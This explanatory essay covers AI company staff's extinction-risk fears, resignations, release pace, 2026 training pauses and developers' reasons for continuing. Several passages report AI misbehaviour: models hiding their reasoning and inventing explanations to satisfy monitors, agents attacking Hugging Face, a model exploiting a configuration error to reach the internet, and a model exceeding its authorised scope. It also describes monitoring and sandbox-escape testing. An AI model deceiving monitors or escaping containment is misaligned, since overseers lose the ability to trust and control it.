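Employees' jobs matter a lot if their estimates of the risk are right. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, a safety researcher whose work reduces that risk by one part in a million saves 800 lives on average (8 billion × 0.1 ÷ 1,000,000). A colleague whose work on stronger models raises the risk by the same proportion causes 800 deaths on average. The numbers are invented, but they show how a person could sincerely fear extinction and think it would be wrong to quit a safety job, and why a pretraining researcher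 who shares the fear is in a harder position. If someone equally good would otherwise do either job, most of that benefit or harm would happen anyway.

Coxon had tried moving to safety research, and he left anyway. Irving doubts that such work is enough while the companies keep their present speed. He says that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down", and that the companies' version of pacing is to avoid speeding up a lot. Hubinger admits that there is no plan. This is a reason to stay, because it makes each additional alignment researcher more valuable, but also a reason to leave, because it makes them less likely to finish in time.

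Coxon answered the argument that leaving changes nothing by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. A company can easily replace one researcher but would struggle to replace a few hundred. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If so, one resignation could matter by changing what colleagues and potential recruits think of the company.

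Mowshowitz credits Coxon with the tipping point for a "preference cascade", in which seeing others speak publicly leads people to voice opinions they had kept private. The quick replies from Coxon's colleagues fit this description. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came four days after Coxon resigned, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, so Coxon's influence on the essay is uncertain. Hubinger, who did not resign, drew more than 40 million views with his reply. Speaking up may therefore have mattered more than leaving, although far fewer people would have read Hubinger's post if Coxon hadn't left first.

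Some employees stay because they want to influence decisions, which can become a reason to keep quiet. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described in 2024 how staff feared losing their say in what the company did if they spoke out. Outsiders can hardly check whether someone who stays silent to preserve influence ever uses it. Turner says that people known inside Google for caring about ethics largely failed to act when the military contract came up, and Campbell's account of OpenAI is similarly discouraging. Wiblin is more optimistic. He thinks that pressure from inside and outside has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing. He is arguing for more such pressure, so he has reason to emphasise the successes.

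Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. On that view, even an influential, well-intentioned employee may be unable to provide that oversight, since a company can reverse its own rules whenever they become expensive.

According to Coxon, many people stay at Anthropic because they think no rival would be as responsible. Company leaders make the same argument. Coxon doesn't dismiss it, but he told Axios that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead.

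A few people may not see human extinction as a catastrophe, so a high probability of it would give them no reason to stop building AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI researchers off the record about why they build something that might kill everyone. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do. He worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, might still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this belief is common in the AI companies.

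### Anonymous warnings in November 2026

Most of the testimony so far comes from people willing to give their names, which leaves out anyone who is worried but afraid for their job. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises a November Axios report on unreleased models at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or made up explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said the models were difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

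Multiple employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how severe the risks are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's impression that concern rises with seniority, unless he meant senior researchers and the employees meant the executives above them. Outsiders can't weigh the motives of anonymous sources or ask what they gave up to speak, and two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff. But outside evaluators with enough access could check what the employees said about how particular models behave, while nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in that way.

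Some staff debated whether to release the models to the public or keep them for internal use, and others wanted new training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but it also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

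## How fast the companies released models, and when they held back

Testimony shows what some employees fear, and release dates and pauses show what their companies did about it. Anyone can check a release date, but a pause happens inside a company, so outsiders often have to rely on the company's own statement that it took place.

### The pace of release

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gap between numbered generations fell from 29 months to 13. Google DeepMind's generations have been more evenly spaced. It released Gemini 1 in December 2023, and the next three generations followed at intervals of about twelve, eleven and ten months. Companies choose these numbers themselves, though, and release many improved models in between. In the autumn of 2026, new models came out weeks apart. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September,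 Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Epoch published the finding in July 2026, so it doesn't cover the autumn releases.

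Some of the 17 changes may mean little. Epoch AI acknowledges that its scores shift slightly as new results arrive and that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. A new leader may also come from the same company as the old one. We would expect frequent changes in a race dynamic, but they also happen in industries where companies don't fear causing extinction, such as phone manufacturing.

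Planned investment is evidence of what the companies expect to do later. In a newsletter about pacing its model development, OpenAI also announced that it had joined a data-centre project in southern Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. A company that expected to stop would have little reason to join such a project. OpenAI could still progress more slowly in the meantime, because a data centre of this size takes years to build and can serve customers as well as train new models.

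Public releases also don't show how the companies use AI internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers' use of coding agents grew rapidly in 2026, the same year it repeatedly paused training.

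### Holding back before 2026

OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Its research continued as usual during this time. Outsiders could judge the decision unusually well because two researchers elsewhere built and published a similar model in August, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

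OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The company says it spent more than six of those months making the model safer. In the meantime, it launched ChatGPT with an older model. Microsoft gave some of the public access to GPT-4 five weeks before the official release, through a preview of its Bing search engine.

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Outsiders had to rely on the company for the training date, but if it is right, Anthropic made a commercial sacrifice by giving up the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had become smaller. The wait ended because rivals had caught up, and Anthropic's explanation did not mention any safety problem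 it had solved.

In these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed sales because of harm they foresaw, but they continued their research. OpenAI made the GPT-2 decision out of fear of spam and fake news, so the decision is not evidence of what the company would do to prevent an existential catastrophe.

### What the companies promised in writing

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels and specified safeguards for each. The idea of levels came from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

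Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead committed to publishing roadmaps of its safety goals and regular risk reports. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

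Anthropic does not appear to have announced a pause in training under the old promise, so outsiders can't say whether the company would have kept that promise. The revision still removed a valuable way to hold Anthropic to account. Under the 2023 policy, an outsider who knew that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could have predicted a halt and accused Anthropic of breaking its word if none came. Under version 3.0, the company can answer that its lead was too small to require a halt.

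OpenAI's equivalent, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs such safeguards while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

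OpenAI's highest level doesn't prohibit release or require a pause of any fixed length. The company may carry on if it decides that its safeguards are good enough. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Self-replication and the undermining of safeguards are closer to what people mean by losing control of AI, but OpenAI put them in a separate group that it was still studying and that had no thresholds yet. After the events of the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that much of the framework dates from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical.

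### Restricted access and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's longest delay of 2026 was for Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected companies used a preview version during that time to find and fix bugs, and the results were visible in public disclosures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, and therefore that the company had a reason to restrict access, but it doesn't show how much of a lead the company lost by waiting.

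OpenAI's pauses came in quick succession over the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, says the company paused access to a model built for long tasks because limited use by staff had revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests missed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed these uses one by one to decide which could resume.

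On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the attack and the preliminary test results for Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. OpenAI also extended its monitoring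 of models that use tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to halt the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false.

OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not only a reaction to the attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for similar developments outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That explanation is plausible for Astra, because the framework had set the threshold in advance, but less so for the restrictions on code and internet access, which OpenAI says it imposed immediately after the attack.

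After its models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It announced both steps on 31 August.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It still had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and then fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October.

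OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think that training was still on hold. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

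During the September pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, but kept GPT-6 Astra available. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said the newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company withholding a nearly finished product because of the model's own behaviour, although the evidence is a press report about tests that outsiders haven't seen.

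### Anthropic's delay, and whether anyone can check it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits that it will make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic's current models also stay on sale during the delay, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*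 (2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch's figures support him, since the median model leads the index for only about seven weeks. But a company can make up for a late start by training faster or by spending more time improving existing models, so the next Claude won't necessarily come out six weeks later.

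Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Exposure is likely if the company kept training in secret, but much less likely if the original date was simply optimistic.

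In its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. This is the best outside evidence that the company changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus would expose it to lawsuits. The company said there that it wanted to better protect the weights from theft. Theft matters for existential risk because a careless developer could use a stolen model, but a company with no fear of extinction would also want to protect its most valuable property.

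Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay, though it does suggest that they were not alarmed. One sign that competition has overridden a company's judgement would be that it was unable to slow down alone, but so far Anthropic has been able to delay by six weeks.

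Anthropic has also adopted a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on more capable successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. As with its offer to admit evaluators, Anthropic has made the larger step depend on others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

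Outside evaluators could eventually settle some of these doubts. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

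In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Evaluators who can see training schedules could confirm the next pause while it is happening. The agreements came too late for evaluators to do this during OpenAI's earlier pauses.

### Warnings and releases in September 2026

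The warnings were loudest in September 2026. The table pairs some of them with what the same company did next. Axios reported OpenAI's statement that Astra had reached the Critical level, and AFP reported that the company had begun releasing it.

| Warning | What the same company did next | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: OpenAI says Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | 3 September: begins releasing Astra, at first to selected organisations | 2 days |
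| 8 September: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% | 22 September: releases Opus 5.5 | 14 days |
| 12 September: Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that companies must improve their models more slowly | 22 September: releases Opus 5.5 | 10 days |
| 12 September: Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees about the need to pace the frontier | By 28 September: shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release |
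| After 12 September: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports Amodei's call | 30 September: announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first | Under 3 weeks |

The short gaps between warnings and releases are less significant than they look, because companies now release models so often that a warning will often come shortly before a release by chance. If a company releases a model every five weeks, the chance that its next release comes within ten days of a given date is 10/35, or about 29%. With three such companies on independent schedules, the chance that at least one releases a model in that time is 1 − (25/35)³, or about 64%. The five-week interval is only an illustration, but it is fairly close to Anthropic's pace that autumn.

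Whether a release contradicts a warning depends on what the warning was about. Hubinger's estimate concerns future superintelligence, and Amodei wanted slower improvement, not a halt. Neither said that selling Opus 5.5 would endanger humanity, and Anthropic must have finished most of the work on it before either wrote. A critic can still object that each release brings in money for the next model and pushes rivals to respond. That is a good objection to the companies' strategy, but the critic would have to show that releases speed up the development of the systems that Hubinger and Amodei fear.

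Astra comes closest to a contradiction, since OpenAI released it two days after warning about it. In OpenAI's view, its safeguards resolved the conflict. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. The framework permits release on those terms. People who trust the safeguards will see a company following its own rules, but skeptics will see one that reached its highest danger level and released the model 27 days after the first public alarm. The danger was cyberattacks, and OpenAI did not say that Astra might cause an existential catastrophe.

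Whether a warning changed the date or terms of anything the company had already planned is a better measure than the number of days. Opus 5.5 shows no sign of such a change. GPT-6.1 Astra does, but a failed test caused it, and no evidence links it to Altman's remark about pacing.

### The position in December 2026

At the beginning of December OpenAI was training its most capable models again and Anthropic was not yet pretraining its next one. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now requires a "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence that a model behaves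 as intended, and accepts that this will slow releases. OpenAI has also built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Google kept releasing models during Anthropic's delay. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. If Google uses these weeks to pull ahead, Anthropic's next decision about a delay will be harder.

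Most of the year's pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result, but the companies' leaders had believed in the danger for much longer. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, yet Anthropic announced no comparable halt to training for almost three years afterwards. The companies may have needed to see their own models misbehave because an estimated probability wasn't enough to make them pause. Or they may always have meant to slow down once models became capable enough to be dangerous, and the incidents happened because models had reached that point. Amodei changed his mind because of both the attack on Hugging Face and faster progress, but these came in the same summer, so the timing of the pauses can't show which mattered more.

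Anthropic's mixed record makes it hard to attribute any one decision to belief. Mowshowitz observes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice for reasons that aren't obvious from outside. Still, the companies probably wouldn't have left training runs idle, withheld products and transferred more than 100 engineers if nobody in charge took the risks seriously. Concern about those risks has changed some decisions for weeks or a few months at a time, mostly after something went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new frontier models between September and November.

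## The reasons developers give for continuing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in writing why they keep building a technology that they consider dangerous. OpenAI gave its reasons in its 2018 charter and a 2023 essay, and Anthropic in a March 2023 statement of its views on safety. The heads of both companies returned to the subject in 2026. The companies make four arguments: the benefits of AI outweigh the risk, somebody will build it anyway, safety research needs the most capable models, and gradual release lets society adapt.

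### The benefits outweigh the risk

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI expects AGI to bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge, and concludes that it is neither possible nor desirable for society to "stop its development forever". Amodei is more specific, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

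The argument that AI's benefits justify continuing has three premises: advanced AI would bring very large benefits, people can't get those benefits nearly as soon without it, and the danger is small enough (or developers can make it small enough) for the benefits to be worth it. The first two are forecasts about systems nobody has built yet. The third is partly a value judgement, because two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk of extinction a cure for cancer would justify. Economists have built models of that trade-off.

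Even if all three premises are true, they show only that people should build AGI at some point. OpenAI rejects stopping forever, but a critic who wants a five-year delay is asking to give up only five years of benefits. Amodei's version of the argument addresses this objection better, since some people who are ill now would die during the delay. He still wants to slow down to gain time for alignment work.

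The existential risk from AI falls on eight billion people, and nobody has asked most of them to accept it. A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation without the patient's consent, however good the odds. Founders and investors would die along with everyone else if things went wrong, but they get a far larger share of the profits if things go well. According to the commentary that NDTV syndicated, the benefits may outweigh the risks, but the decision still deserves a more democratic process. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, an objection that would stand even if Amodei's concern were entirely genuine.

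Both companies agree in principle that the public should have a say in decisions about AI. OpenAI called in 2023 for public consultation on major decisions. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should determine the key decisions about AI, and Amodei writes that society must have a say. The consultation described in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is narrower. The examples given are a grant programme for democratic ways of deciding how models behave, and an invitation to comment on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for that behaviour. People could tell OpenAI what ChatGPT should refuse to do, but neither exercise was about whether the company should build superintelligence.

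A developer could reply that people consent to shared risks through their governments, as they do with nuclear power stations, and that the US government has refused to slow AI down. This reply has some force for Americans, but an American election doesn't give people in Kenya or Brazil a say over a risk they share. NDTV reports that two-thirds of people in the US say AI is moving too fast. Some of them were probably thinking of jobs or deepfakes, so the figure doesn't show that they refuse to accept the existential risk, but it is hard to interpret as consent.

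The companies have also not said how much risk would be too much. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, and OpenAI says it would change its plans if the balance of upsides and downsides shifted. Neither statement includes a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that accepts a 5% risk would also accept 30%.

### Somebody will build it anyway

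The plainest statement of this argument is in an email from OpenAI's founding period, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The writer doubts that anyone can stop humanity from developing AI, and so thinks it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In its charter, OpenAI added that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic's founders later reasoned similarly about OpenAI, and in 2026 Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The rival changed from Google to OpenAI to China, but each time the founders concluded that they should build AI themselves.

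The argument needs four premises:

1. Others will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
2. The company would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead, and its care would reduce the risk.
3. It has a realistic chance of leading, or of influencing whoever does.
4. Its entry doesn't speed everybody up so much that the extra danger cancels the gain.

All four are empirical claims. Some invented numbers show how they fit together. Suppose that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. If the company enters, it has a 30% chance of leading, and if it leads it cuts the risk to 10%. Otherwise the risk stays at 20%. The expected risk after entry is

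0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 3% + 14% = 17%

so entry saves 3 percentage points. But the new company also competes with the others for customers, staff and investment, and they may respond by moving faster and testing less. If this adds 2 points to the risk, the total is 19% and entering was still right. If it adds 4 points, the total is 21% and the world would have been safer without the careful company. The break-even point is 3 points, which is the chance of leading multiplied by the reduction in risk if the company leads (0.3 × 10).

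| Assumption | Expected risk before any speed-up | Speed-up that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of leading, risk falls to 10% | 17% | 3 points |
| Only a 10% chance of leading | 19% | 1 point |
| Less careful than it believes, so risk falls only to 18% | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| Improves its rivals too, so risk is 19% when they lead | 16.3% | 3.7 points |

The gain is the product of two estimates, so it shrinks quickly if either is too optimistic. A founder has to be right about both her company's prospects and its character, and people starting a company are rarely good judges of either.

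Every developer can also believe the premise about character, that it is more careful than its rivals. According to NDTV's commentary, each company doubts its rivals' judgement. Suppose three companies run the calculation above, and each expects its entry to lower the risk by 3 points through greater care and raise it by 2 by speeding up the others. Each concludes that it should enter. If none of them is in fact more careful than the rest, they speed each other up without the expected reduction, and the risk rises from 20% to 26%.

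As a safeguard against this, OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. People who want a careful developer to win, and don't mind which one, would make such a promise. But it left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was careful enough, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing. Altman's principles of April 2026, which Euronews (2026) compared with the charter, do not repeat the promise. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing.

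### Is it inevitable, and could anything make a company stop?

Karpf rejects the first premise, that others will build advanced AI regardless. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and regulation changes what is profitable. The premise can also be self-fulfilling. If each developer continues because it expects the others to, they will all be right, even though they could all stop together.

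The argument that others will build the same systems anyway also leaves out when they would build them. Without the new entrant, rivals might build them ten years later, with ten more years of safety research, and the risk would then be lower than if those rivals had hurried.

China is the hardest case for Karpf's reply, because American regulation doesn't bind Chinese companies. But that is a reason for the US to stay ahead, not to go as fast as it can. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft of models. If those measures preserve a lead, American companies can use part of it to proceed more cautiously, and Amodei now says they should. This is a change of emphasis from his January 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read as a commitment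 to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls the argument "unfalsifiable circular logic" and suspects that if Anthropic reasons this way, "nothing could make it stop". Under the argument, a higher estimate of the risk never counts in favour of stopping. If the danger is small, Anthropic should build, and if the danger is large, it matters even more that Anthropic gets there before someone careless.

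Three months earlier, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. It also said a slowdown would probably be good for the world, unless it let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson's charge is therefore too strong, but the condition is hard to meet. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic points out that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind nuclear treaties. It says it will research how to verify a pause, and a fair test of how much it wants one would be whether it puts serious money and staff into that research.

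Olson also wrote in September that Anthropic was "simply not slowing down", and two months later the company announced its delay of at least six weeks. So Anthropic could slow down, at least briefly, for reasons other than a global agreement. The delay is good for its reputation but complicates its argument, since a company that can delay six weeks alone might be able to delay longer. Anthropic argues against going further alone on the grounds that a unilateral pause would change which company is ahead without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

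### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push its rivals to copy them. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Recruitment is one of the market forces. Amodei asks people who accept a job because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This strategy corresponds to the last row of the calculation's table, where the entrant reduces the risk even when a rival leads.

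There is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that others had followed Anthropic's scaling policy within months. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months after that policy. Within days of Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators, Altman promised the same. The timing suggests imitation, but OpenAI may already have been working on its framework, and its own attack on Hugging Face also gave it a reason to admit evaluators.

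Companies can also follow each other in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. A policy that rivals copied in 2023 is less valuable if its strongest commitment later lapses.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz builds on this to object that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about that, rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and still not be safe. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't have to lead, since Amodei says a company can raise others' standards from second place. Amodei answers that its influence would be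 weaker. How much weaker is an important empirical question, because being first may matter more for speeding up the field than for setting a good example.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, while still at OpenAI. These laws predict how much a model improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Partly because of these results, the same group led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Critics could use this history against the company, since people who later started it out of concern for safety had already shown the industry how to make faster progress.

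OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, about ten weeks later. Anthropic's own effect is clearest in 2024, when its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index, and the leads that followed were much shorter. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race, while reportedly preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

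In the companies' defence, the race had other causes. Google bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. *Core views on AI safety* also says that the computing power behind the largest models was already growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. Google or someone else would probably have built large language models eventually. Anthropic also tried to limit its effect on the race. It generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, and it held back the first version of Claude from public release in 2022. After 2024, Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers all competed for the lead, so Anthropic isn't solely responsible for the short leads of recent years.

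Matuschak complains in *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, that the company says nothing about incentives in *Core views on AI safety*. He argues that its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. He also finds no account of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. Anthropic does admit in the document that safety-motivated research could speed up dangerous deployment, and says this concern shapes its governance and hiring, but it doesn't explain why those arrangements would withstand the pressure he describes. Amodei's later account of the race to the top answers part of the complaint about other labs.

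Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI, so nobody can measure how much its founding sped up each advance. Amodei concedes that such an effect exists, so the dispute is mostly about its size and whether better safety practices made up for it.

The answer also depends on when development speeds up. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, bringing GPT-3 forward by a year did little harm, as long as it did not shorten the time between models worth studying and dangerous ones. Shortening that period does harm because it leaves researchers less time to study alignment. Anthropic's progress in automating AI research since the summer of 2026 may therefore matter more than its founding did.

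A person could also believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. Closing it would not undo its past effect on the race, but would mean losing its safety researchers and practices. The decision then depends on how the future good from its influence compares with how much it would speed up the race by staying in it.

### Safety research needs frontier models

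Anthropic says a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. *Core views on AI safety* gives four grounds for this. Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge their answers more easily. Researchers also need to know how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will have to come from those models. Anthropic adds that ordinary customer access isn't enough, because researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or retrain it have to develop it in-house. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic researcher, says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology.

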